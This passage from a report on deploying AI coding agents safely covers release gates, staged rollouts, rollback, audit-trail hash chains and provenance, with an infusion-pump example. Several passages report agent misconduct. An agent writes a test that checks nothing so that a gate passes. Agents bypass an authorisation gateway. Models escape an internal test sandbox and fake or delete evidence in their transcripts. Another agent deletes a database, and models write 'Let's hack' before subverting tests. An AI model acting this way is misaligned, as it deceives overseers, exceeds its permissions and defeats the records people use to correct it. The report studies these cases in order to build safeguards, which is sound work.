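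| Work under ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible automation | Helpfulness of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the data that trains and tests the system | High | High |
| Verifying that the system meets its requirements | High | Medium |
| Validating that it is safe in real conditions | Medium | Medium |
| Planning the safety work | Medium | High |
| Building the argument that the system is safe | Medium | High |
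| Turning safety goals into requirements | Low | Medium |

All of this work needed a person in the loop. Only data management was also rated suitable for looser supervision, where a person monitors the work and steps in when necessary.

The ratings fall as the work has less of a written standard to check against. Verification checks a system against its requirements, while writing the requirements means deciding what "safe" will mean. The pump request that gave a limit of 50 when the pharmacist meant 5 shows why engineers might be reluctant to hand that step to AI. One interviewee partly disagreed and thought AI could improve requirements, because people get lazy when writing them.

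These are the opinions of a small group, most of them in Sweden, and nobody measured how well the tools performed. The interviews are more informative about why companies want automation. Participants described standards that expect evidence for each product release, while their teams ship thousands of updates. Most companies had no formal process for following ISO/PAS 8800.

### How automated checks fail

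A rule may fail to cover a hazard. The pump manufacturer's pseudocode starts by listing the safety requirements linked to the changed code. If nobody has linked the file of dose limits to a requirement, the list is empty, the loop has nothing to check, and the engine allows a change that raises a limit from 5 to 50. A safer rule would deny any change to an unlinked file until a person records why the file needs no link.

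Turning a rule into an automatic check can also narrow what the rule covers. An example instruction from the Department of War prohibits an agent from revealing network addresses, server names and login details, and includes a pattern that matches four groups of up to three digits separated by full stops. A pipeline check built from that pattern alone would catch the address 10.0.0.1 but miss every server name and every address in the newer IPv6 format. It would also flag a harmless version number such as 10.2.3.1.

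Evidence can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. A security scan from Monday is out of date on Tuesday if someone has since disclosed a new vulnerability in one of the components. The build hash still matches, so a rule that checks only the hash will accept the scan. The military criteria address this by having teams explain how they check their stored component lists against new vulnerabilities. A time limit also helps. FedRAMP (2026) requires providers applying for certification for the first time to have checked their package within the previous seven days.

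A broken monitor can cause the same problem, because a dashboard may keep showing the last good result. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to treat a failure of the checking process as a vulnerability. A hazard analysis can also become outdated, for example when a hospital starts using a pump designed for adults on a ward for newborns. Hashes and timers won't detect this change, so someone has to tell the manufacturer.

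An agent may satisfy the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. The pump rule requires a passing test linked to each requirement. An agent told to get the release through could write a test that checks nothing, link it to the dose requirement and be allowed to proceed. The agent that wrote a throwaway demo for its acceptance tests did something similar.

The manufacturer can make this harder by requiring the test for a repair to fail on the faulty build and pass on the repaired one. The Department of War suggests measuring how many meaningful checks each generated test contains and how many deliberately inserted faults the tests catch. People also satisfy rules only on paper. A participant in Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's study said of compliance with the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims". Automation could make such claims easier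 to expose if it tests the product, but it could also make them easier to produce if it only fills in the forms.

Finally, someone may loosen the rule. A team under deadline pressure might change "no serious vulnerabilities" to "no critical vulnerabilities", or grant a temporary exception and forget to end it. Every release afterwards passes, and the dashboard looks better. FedRAMP 20x leaves some room for this by design. In its advice to providers, also titled *Key Security Indicators*, FedRAMP explains that it mostly doesn't mandate specific numbers, so a provider could choose measurements that are easy to meet. FedRAMP relies on assessors and customers to notice when this happens.

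Keeping agents from editing the gates removes only part of this risk, since people loosen rules too. A company can require a named person outside the delivery team to approve each rule change, and give every exception an expiry date. It can also keep a set of test releases that the gate should reject, such as one with the pump's dose limit set to 50, and run them through the gate whenever a rule changes. If the gate allows any of them, the company can fix the rule before applying it to real releases.

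## Releasing in stages, stopping and rolling back

Some faulty changes will pass every gate, so companies often release software to a few machines first and watch what happens. Releasing in stages matters more as AI agents start more of the releases. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) quotes figures from Vercel, a web hosting company, showing that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million deployments a day in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments were previews.

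### How a staged release works

Suppose the pump manufacturer has 30,000 pumps in hospitals and wants to release the version that rechecks the dose whenever the weight changes. It first installs the new version on 1,000 pumps, which engineers call the canary group. The other 29,000 keep the old version and serve as the control group.

The manufacturer chooses what to measure before the trial starts, such as unexpected restarts and failed self-tests. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends no more than about a dozen measures, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice. The limits need to be strict enough for the pipeline to catch bad releases without stopping good ones. For the pump, a limit on refused doses would need particular care, because the new version is meant to refuse more.

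The pipeline then compares the two groups over the same period. Comparing the new version with the previous week's figures is riskier, because a difference might only mean that the ward was busier. The pipeline also has to keep the two groups' figures separate. In Google's example, 5% of traffic goes to a new version that fails on 20% of requests. The overall error rate is then only 1%, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise.

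Comparing pumps on the new version with pumps on the old one can fail when the two groups share equipment. If the new version overloads the server that sends dose limits to every pump, the pumps on the old version will slow down too, and the groups will look equally bad. Google therefore advises checking fixed targets as well as the difference between the groups.

If the new version does as well as the old one, the pipeline extends it to more machines. If it does clearly worse, the pipeline restores the old version. If the result is unclear, the pipeline can pause the release and call an engineer.

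AWS has described how it releases changes in stages, mostly without anyone watching. A change goes first to a single machine or a small share of requests, usually at most 10% of those in the area, and stays there for at least an hour. It then spreads through a region with few requests, and then a busy one where customers are likely to use all the new code. The pipeline waits at least 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group of regions. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. If an alarm goes off during that time, the pipeline rolls the change back, often before the on-call engineer starts work on the problem.

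Staged release prevents some incidents, but far from all. The navigation company Waze estimated that staged release could prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. The payments company Stripe made 5,978 releases of its payment interfaces in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, paddo reports. Stripe didn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, so the number doesn't show how many faults the system caught.

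### What a small trial can miss

The formula for at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a trial will reveal a fault. For a fault that strikes one device in 10,000 during the trial, p is 0.0001:

| Devices in the trial | Chance that the fault strikes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | About 63% |
| 30,000 | About 95% |

The manufacturer's trial on 1,000 pumps would therefore miss this fault nine times in ten. A trial on 30,000 would probably reveal it, but that would mean releasing the software to every pump in use.

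Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears. Suppose one pump in 1,000 restarts unexpectedly during any trial of this length. Among 30,000 pumps, there would be about 30 such restarts, and the fault would add three. Chance typically moves the total by five or six (√30 ≈ 5.5), so the extra three would not stand out. If the fault instead caused something that never normally happens, a single case might be enough to reveal it.

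A longer trial helps catch harms that take time to appear. According to paddo, in April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding tool to three changes, one of which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Showing such a change to 5% of users for six hours would reveal little if the complaints arrived three weeks later.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells a security program, which it calls a sensor, that runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. In 2024, the company released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It didn't stage its content updates, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for. It classed these as configuration data, not code.

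CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature released that February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never read that input. The first four content updates for the feature didn't use the 21st input either, and they all worked.

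On 19 July, a new update required the sensor to compare the 21st input with a specific value. An automated validator checked the update against the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and passed it. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its input data and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that in those 78 minutes the update reached more than 8 million Windows systems, which began restarting repeatedly.

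Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but couldn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after a release that had lasted little more than an hour.

CrowdStrike's review says the company released the update because of a stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of the four earlier updates. Four successes would be very weak evidence even if the updates had been comparable, since a failure rate of 50% would still produce four clean releases about 6% of the time. These updates were not comparable, because none of them had used the part of the feature that was broken.

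A trial on a few dozen machines would almost certainly have caught this fault. The crash came the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of routine notification, so it probably affected nearly every computer that loaded the file. CrowdStrike has reason to release content updates quickly, since they respond to new attacks and a delay leaves customers exposed, but an hour's trial would have been a small delay for an update meant to gather data on possible new techniques.

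CrowdStrike has since started releasing content updates in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when and where they receive them. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mistake in an update should no longer crash the computer.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A staged release wouldn't have prevented the AWS outage, because the fault was already in production. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of the same automated program interfered with each other while managing records in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a service's name into the network addresses of its machines.

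One program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan for which machines each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply these plans independently, so the others can continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

On 19 October, one enactor was unusually slow. It had already made its check, but while it worked through its list, a second enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow enactor then reached the entry for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, and replaced the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the second enactor had begun deleting outdated plans, including the one now in use. That removed every address for DynamoDB in the northern Virginia region and prevented any enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system.

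| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 2:25 am | The DNS records are complete again |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy capacity |
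| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

Correcting the records took less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this recovery, so its engineers tried several remedies before restarts worked.

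The automatic safeguard that removes machines when they fail health checks caused a further problem. Some new machines failed only because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, so the safeguard took usable capacity out of service until engineers turned it off. AWS is now limiting how much capacity it can remove. A similar limit is sensible for any automatic response that could do damage by acting on wrong information.

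The outage also affected some internal tools, which engineers had to repair before they could continue the recovery. It prevented customers from opening support cases until 2:40 am.

Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help if that version contains the same hidden fault. Later that month, Microsoft's Azure Front Door service failed for eight and a half hours, even though it had a staged rollout and a saved copy of a working configuration. paddo explains that valid customer settings triggered a dormant bug when two versions of the control system processed them. Microsoft had no test that covered both versions together.

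### Data that the old version cannot read

A rollback restores the old program, but the new program may have changed the data. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a version that starts compressing the data it saves. The old version can't decompress that data, so rolling back would cause errors.

After a rollback, the old version of a pump's software might read the new version's data incorrectly. Suppose the new version stores weights in grams, so an 8 kg infant's weight is saved as 8,000. The old version reads this as 8,000 kg. For an infusion of 80 micrograms per minute, it calculates a dose of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute and allows the infusion, although the true dose is 10, twice the limit.

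AWS avoids this kind of problem by splitting the change into two releases. For the pump, the first release would read both formats but keep writing kilograms. Once every pump had it, a second release would start writing grams. The manufacturer could then roll back the second release safely, because the first can already read grams. It could not safely roll back the first release too, so AWS usually waits a few days between the two. AWS also tests rollback by updating about half the machines in a test environment, then the rest, and then rolling them all back.

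Other effects can't be reversed this way, such as a payment that the bank can't recall or, as at PocketOS, a deletion that also removes backups. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a suggestion that fixed scripts carry out critical tasks instead of agents, and save an "undo file" with the original state. An undo file could restore a pump's settings, but it couldn't remove a drug already in a patient's blood.

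### Vehicles, aircraft and pumps

A website can usually restart a failed server while others handle its requests, but a vehicle on the road has no spare to take over. On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some Wrangler plug-in hybrids. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall* warns owners that the update could make a processor in the hybrid system reset while the vehicle is moving, cutting power and possibly causing a crash. Electrek reports that some drivers suddenly lost power and that, according to owners' posts, several dealers knew nothing about the update. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, according to KTVU's *Chrysler recalls over 24,000 Jeeps due to possible loss of drive power* (2025).

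Going back to the old software solved Jeep's problem, and The Drive's *Jeep issues emergency recall for OTA bricked Wrangler 4xes* notes that this was safe because the update hadn't fixed anything critical. A rollback could be riskier for the pump manufacturer. If its new version sometimes freezes the screen, going back would stop the freezing but restore the fault that lets a corrected weight go unchecked. The manufacturer would have to decide which danger is worse, and might need to keep the new version while hospitals add a manual check.

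Late on a Saturday in October 2021, Tesla released a version of its driver assistance software to a limited group of early users. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* says customers began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for vehicles that hadn't installed it. On affected vehicles, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored older software, or did both. This stopped the false braking, but cars with automatic braking switched off also wouldn't brake by themselves in a real emergency.

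The limited release contained the problem, and the later recall covered only 11,704 vehicles, according to Claims Journal (2021). But the trial took place on public roads, so the fault put both the participants and other drivers at risk. In a safety-critical setting, a staged release exposes fewer people to a fault, but the first of them can still be hurt. Trials on test tracks, in simulators or on pumps disconnected from patients should therefore come first.

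Some harms are too rare for any reasonable trial to reveal. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to a copy of the official record published by NTSB Reports (2025). Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the design of the flight control software as a possible contributing factor. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reports the company's warning that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data and that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. A few test flights would be unlikely to encounter such radiation.

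For most of the newer aircraft, the fix was a software change that ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes as essentially the reversal of a recent update, which took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps the original order to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to where engineers could do the work. The rollback was possible because a parked aircraft is safe and an earlier version of the software was acceptable. A pump in the middle of an infusion may not be safe to stop, and it may not have an acceptable earlier version.

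### What a stop mechanism needs

CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written with the FBI and an Australian agency after the CrowdStrike outage, says teams may need an automatic breaker or an emergency stop during a release. Either one has to work while the system it protects is failing, so its trigger should depend on that system as little as possible. A crashed computer can't report an error, so an alarm that only counts errors may never go off. AWS's pipelines therefore also roll back if the number of requests suddenly drops to zero. The agent that makes a release shouldn't be able to change the trigger or its thresholds, since that would give it control-plane authority.

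Once triggered, the mechanism has to put the system into a safe state, meaning one unlikely to hurt anyone until people have dealt with the fault. For an infusion pump, the safe state depends on the drug. Stopping a painkiller for a few minutes may be acceptable, but a patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion could die if it stops. Continuing at the last rate would protect that patient, unless that rate was an overdose. Clinicians and engineers have to choose the safe state for each use before the release, and the pump should sound an alarm so that a nurse can take over. The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by installing updates only when no patient is attached.

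Someone must have the authority to stop a release at any hour without first finding a manager. A nurse might take one pump out of use, while an on-call engineer halts the update for every hospital. CISA recommends written limits for acceptable error rates and a clear process for involving senior staff. Stopping should probably be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a faulty release. The exception is a release that fixes a serious danger, because pausing it leaves patients exposed.

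The company also has to test the mechanism regularly. As paddo points out, a switch for turning off a feature has to exist before the emergency, because adding one during an outage requires the deployment the team is trying to avoid. CISA calls for simulated incidents and says recovery plans need extra care where automatic rollback is impossible. AWS is adding tests of the server recovery process, which had no established procedure in October.

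Finally, people have to be available and able to do the work by hand. AWS normally starts releases during working hours, and many of its teams also avoid Fridays, because an automatic rollback sometimes needs manual repairs afterwards. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. A company can do that only if it has another way to keep the records correct. A hospital likewise needs spare pumps and nurses who can calculate a dose by hand. Engineers who leave routine releases to agents will get less practice, so some drills should require them to stop a release and restore the old version with the agents switched off.

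## Audit trails that an outsider can trust

After a faulty release, investigators depend on the audit trail, the record of each change, to learn what the agent did and who allowed it. An outsider reading that record, such as a regulator, a hospital or a court, may have good reason to doubt the company that kept it.

### What the record has to hold

Suppose an agent repairs the pump's dose check so that it runs again whenever the weight changes. The record of that change needs at least the following:

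| Part of the record | What it holds for the pump |
|---|---|
| Request | The hospital's complaint and the description of the repair |
| Identity | Which agent did the work, and the engineer and company it acted for |
| Model | The exact version, since a product name can cover several |
| Instructions | The standing instructions and the text of the task |
| Tools and settings | What the agent could use, with which permissions |
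| Actions and results | Each command as sent, and what came back |
| Tests | Each result, with the hash of the build it tested |
| Policy decisions | Each "allow" or "deny", with the version of the rule |
| Approval | Who approved, when, what they saw and which build they approved |
| Release | The content hash of the file installed on the pumps |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for every action. It separately records the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and what changed as a result. An investigator needs all three, because a faulty tool could turn a proposal to restart a server into a more harmful action.

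The record's approval field includes the prompt that the approver saw. If someone had approved Kiro's work at AWS, that prompt would show whether they saw "delete and recreate" or only a request for access. The record also lists the documents the agent read, with a hash of each. In the Amazon retail incident that began with advice from an outdated wiki, investigators could have used such a list to go straight to the page and identify the version the tool had used.

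When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's entry points back to the request in the first agent's log. Tallam also includes the whole chain of delegation in the log, since recording only the last agent doesn't show whose authority that agent was using.

Separate fields make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an attack and looked for the one entry in which a safety rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant, while a search of the right field returned only the correct entry. They had planted the failure and written the queries themselves, so a real investigation would probably be harder.

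### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An engineer with write access to an ordinary log can change "fail" to "pass" and leave no trace. A hash chain makes that edit visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both:

hash of entry i = H(content of entry i, hash of entry i − 1)

H is the function that computes the hash. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

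| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent submits a repair to the dose check | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Dose-limit test on build 52: fail | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | Pipeline releases build 52 | b90a | 2f6d |

Suppose a manager changes the test result in entry 2 to "pass". The hash of entry 2 is now d47c, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b90a, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The manager can write d47c into entry 3, but this changes the hash of entry 3 from 2f6d to 815e. In a longer log, the manager would have to update every later entry in the same way.

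The last entry in a hash chain is the weak point because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain revealed the tampering at nine positions, but not at the end of the log.

They closed this gap by grouping entries into batches, each with a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, repeating until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The tree also lets a company prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100 by sharing about seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 entries.

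This protection adds little overhead. In tests, recording an action took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, and the delay is negligible next to the time an agent spends waiting for a build.

### When the company rebuilds the chain

In those tests, the attacker changed one entry and left the rest of the log alone. But the manufacturer runs the log, so it could edit entry 2, recalculate every later hash and rebuild the batches within seconds. The new log would be consistent, and an outsider who had never seen the old one couldn't tell. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created a second, internally consistent version of a log, neither the chain nor the batches revealed it.

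The remedy is anchoring, which means regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside the company's control. If the manufacturer sends 2f6d to the hospital on the day of the release, the hospital can later compare it with the log, which would end in 815e if it had been rebuilt. The hospital can hold the hash without seeing the log's contents. With anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected the second version in all ten trials, as expected from the way the method works.

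The choice of anchor depends on whom the parties trust. A timestamping authority signs a statement that it received a hash at a certain time. A transparency log is a public list that anyone can check and that its operator can only add to. The parties have to agree beforehand on who operates either one. A public blockchain removes the need for that agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. They think a blockchain is justified only when the parties haven't settled on a neutral intermediary. A pump manufacturer and its regulator could easily settle on one, so a timestamping authority would probably be enough.

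Anchoring protects only what came before the latest anchor. If an agent takes one action a second and the company anchors every 1,000 actions, an intruder can rewrite up to about 17 minutes of history. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an incident like it could fit between two anchors. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests anchoring high-impact events, such as approvals and privilege changes, immediately and leaving routine messages for the next batch.

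Agents may tamper with their own logs. Brömme describes an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's models got around the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test and reached outside systems, including those of the AI model host Hugging Face. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Some tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts, and a few managed to fake records of tool calls. An agent should therefore be able to write to its log only through a recorder it doesn't control.

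### Receipts from the systems an agent calls

With anchoring, the company still writes the entries. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should write them instead. For example, when an agent asks a cloud provider to delete a volume, the provider signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt gives the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. The provider encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. An intruder who controls the agent and its machine can't forge the receipt without the provider's key.

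Someone who steals that key could sign false receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Figuera's design therefore uses the time the log accepted a receipt to decide whether to trust it, and ignores the time written in the receipt.

Receipts also have gaps. An agent that deletes files on its own machine calls no outside service, so nobody issues a receipt. A service could also collude with the company. And if a log operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass every check. An owner who needs the full set therefore has to download the whole log or have services publish to several logs.

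The owner finds receipts by searching for the token the agent used, and the search has to cover every token the company has issued. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so a search for only the agent's own token would have missed the deletion.

The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. Until that changes, a company can get part of the benefit by comparing its agent's log with the activity records its cloud provider already keeps.

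### What an intact log does not prove

A hash chain with good anchors shows that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but the entry may have been false when the recorder wrote it. For example, if an agent writes a test that checks nothing, the log will preserve a "pass". Brömme warns that a compromised recorder could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, and every later check would succeed.

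The log may also be incomplete. Numbering the entries reveals when one is missing, but not when an action never reached the recorder. In Kodathala's tests, agents with built-in command-line tools bypassed the gateway that was supposed to authorise them, and they would have bypassed a recorder in the same place. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a log may be incomplete, but suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running, which would make a bypass harder to hide.

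An anchor shows that an entry existed by a certain time, so it can't show by itself that the quality manager approved the pump release before it went out. If the company anchors both events in the same batch, the evidence for their order is the recorder's numbering. The company could prove the order to an outsider by anchoring the approval first and having the gate wait for confirmation before releasing.

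Finally, a record can be true and complete and still describe a bad decision, such as releasing the pump with a dose limit of 50 instead of 5. An approval entry shows that someone clicked a button, but it is little evidence of what they understood.

### Where a file came from

Provenance is a record of where a piece of software came from and how it was built. It links the file the hospital receives to the events recorded in the log. A signed provenance statement is called an attestation.

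Three open projects provide most of the tools for building these audit trails. With one of them, in-toto, a project's owner signs a list of the steps in the pipeline and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a statement with the hashes of its input and output files. If someone swaps a file between the build and the release, the hashes no longer match.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a build can be trusted. Level 1 requires provenance to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign it, and at Level 3 the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps. An agent that can edit the build script could forge provenance at Level 1, but at Level 3 it would have to break into the build service.

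Sigstore makes signing easier because nobody has to guard a signing key for years. A developer or an automated workflow proves its identity through an ordinary login service and gets a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in Rekor, a public transparency log.

Together, these tools could show a hospital that its pump file came from a particular version of the source code and a particular build service, but not that the source code was correct. They also don't normally record which model wrote the code or what instructions the model had. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) points out that the in-toto specification also leaves it to others to judge whether the list of steps is any good.

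### Four conditions for releasing an AI system

Provenance suits ordinary software, whose behaviour follows from its code. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions, tools and settings, and on the documents it can look up. Any of these can change while the code stays the same.

Suppose the pump manufacturer uses an agent to rank complaints from hospitals by urgency. It tests a new version of the agent on old complaints, then lets it handle incoming ones. Azarang sets out four conditions that the records must meet to justify that step.

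The manufacturer must deploy the same artifact it tested and confirm the match by comparing hashes, since two different files can have the same build number.

All the configuration that determines the agent's behaviour must also match. If the provider replaces the model but keeps its name, the manufacturer will be running an agent it never tested, even though every file is identical. Some settings, such as the database address, are supposed to differ, so a strict comparison would block every release. Azarang therefore has the company list in advance which differences block the release and which are only reported.

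The evidence must come from this configuration. The manufacturer can't reuse last month's test results if it has since rewritten the instructions.

The approval must cover what the manufacturer actually deployed. Someone with the authority to approve it for this use must have done so after the evidence was available.

Azarang started from a pipeline that broke these conditions unnoticed. It had behavioural tests and a gate that could block a release, and it approved a release on the basis of 14 evidence records. In all 14, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty. The one remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The company fixed the fault within a week, but its own checks had never flagged it.

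A company can skip the extra work if it keeps the model version fixed, stores the instructions and tools in the code repository, and prevents the agent from looking anything up while it runs. The hash of the source then covers everything, and ordinary provenance is enough.

### How deep the checks go

Azarang grades pipelines on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Depth | What a release needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
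| 1 | Approval by an authorised person, with no evidence required |
| 2 | A passing automated check, with no hash to tie the result to a particular version |
| 3 | A passing check whose result is tied to a content hash |
| 4 | The same, plus an approval that refers to that hash |

A person's approval and an automated check protect against different mistakes, so depth 2 isn't necessarily safer than depth 1. The important step is from depth 2 to depth 3. The manufacturer's rule that a test result counts only for the exact build tested reaches depth 3, or depth 4 if the quality manager's signature includes the same build hash.

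Azarang examined 30 public projects on GitHub and compared the depth declared in each project's configuration with the depth its published records could support. He chose 15 of them because they used attestation tools, and all 15 declared depth 3. Five of these published everything an outsider needs to confirm that depth. Two released files for which he could find no attestation.

Azarang couldn't check seven others from their releases, because these contained only source code. Their pipelines attest to built files, which the projects presumably publish on separate package registries. Azarang didn't look there, so the attestations may be good, but an outsider can't find them from the release page. Azarang couldn't grade the remaining project either.

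None of the 30 projects declared depth 4. Some settings were visible only to administrators, so a few projects may have had stricter approvals than they appeared to. Still, records that let an outsider match an approval to a specific file seem rare, even among projects that take provenance seriously.

### What platforms record by default

A company's records depend heavily on what its tools save without being asked. Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, of which 20 run delivery pipelines and 27 host models or agents:

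| Recorded by default | Pipeline platforms (of 20) | AI platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash of the artifact | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance | 0 | 11 |
| Version number or name for the AI configuration | 0 | 16 |
| Content hash of the full AI configuration | 0 | 0 |

The main finding is in the last row. By default, no platform saves a hash that would let an outsider confirm that the agent in production has the same model, instructions, tools and settings as the one that passed the tests.

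Most of the AI platforms save a version number instead, which is weaker because the contents behind a number can change. On Google's Vertex AI, a saved version of an agent can point to a storage location, and someone may replace the file there. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers requests without creating a new deployment. Azarang cites a study of the largest public collection of models. It found that about 41% of changes to models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

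The approval row is also worrying. Pipeline platforms usually record who approved a deployment, but most AI platforms don't, and some record only who requested it. Azarang found no platform that checks whether the approval came after the evidence.

The survey covers what vendors' documents describe, and the products may do more or less. Azarang used an AI model to grade each platform twice, the second time without access to the first results. The two gradings disagreed on 4 of the 27 AI platforms in the last row. The first was more generous in those cases, and Azarang used the stricter grade. Ollama, a tool for running models locally, fell just short because its hash covers the model, its standing instructions and its parameters but not the server settings. The findings may also soon be out of date, since OpenAI was due to retire its versioning of agent configurations on 30 November 2026,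 while Anthropic was introducing its own.

Without waiting for the platforms, a company can write the model version, instructions, tool definitions and settings into one file, hash the file and store the hash with each test result and approval. The model remains a weak point if a provider hosts it. Azarang quotes *Silent Updates*, a study of nine model providers and seven hosting services, which found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the documented one.

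### Replaying a change when the model's output varies

An investigator who runs an agent's task again will often see it do something different, because a model usually picks each word partly at random. Even without that randomness, small differences in how the provider's computers group requests can change the result. The provider may also have retired the model before the investigation.

Most of an investigation doesn't require the model to reproduce its output. The investigator can take the patch from the log, apply it to the recorded source code, build it and compare the hash of the result with that of the released file. They can then rerun the tests and give the policy engine the same facts. These steps should produce the same results every time. If the engine now denies a release that it allowed according to the log, the record is wrong or incomplete.

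This works only if the build is reproducible. Many builds aren't, because they insert the current time or download whatever version of a component is newest. Azarang cites a study of package registries which found that provenance statements don't contain complete instructions for rebuilding the software. The pipeline should therefore save the exact versions of its compiler and components too.

To retrace an agent's steps, the investigator also needs each tool's recorded responses, since the live systems will have changed. The replay should run in a sandbox and use those responses, because sending the commands again could repeat a payment or delete a second database.

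Running the model many times can help estimate how likely it was to behave as it did. If an agent would delete the database in 1 of every 50 attempts, an investigator who repeats the task 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no deletion. Twenty runs without a deletion are therefore no reason to doubt a log that shows one.

### Why an agent's account of its reasons is weak evidence

Investigators will also want to know why an agent acted, and the agent will readily give a reason. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote what the founder called a confession. The model generated that text as a plausible continuation of the conversation, with no separate memory of what had led to the deletion. Its explanation may be right, but it is more like a reader's interpretation of the log than a witness's testimony.

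A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, is somewhat better evidence. Google DeepMind's alignment team argues that when a task is hard enough, the model has to work through it in writing. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (gdmalignment, 2026) adds that this reasoning is usually readable in practice because models learn from human language. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a test.

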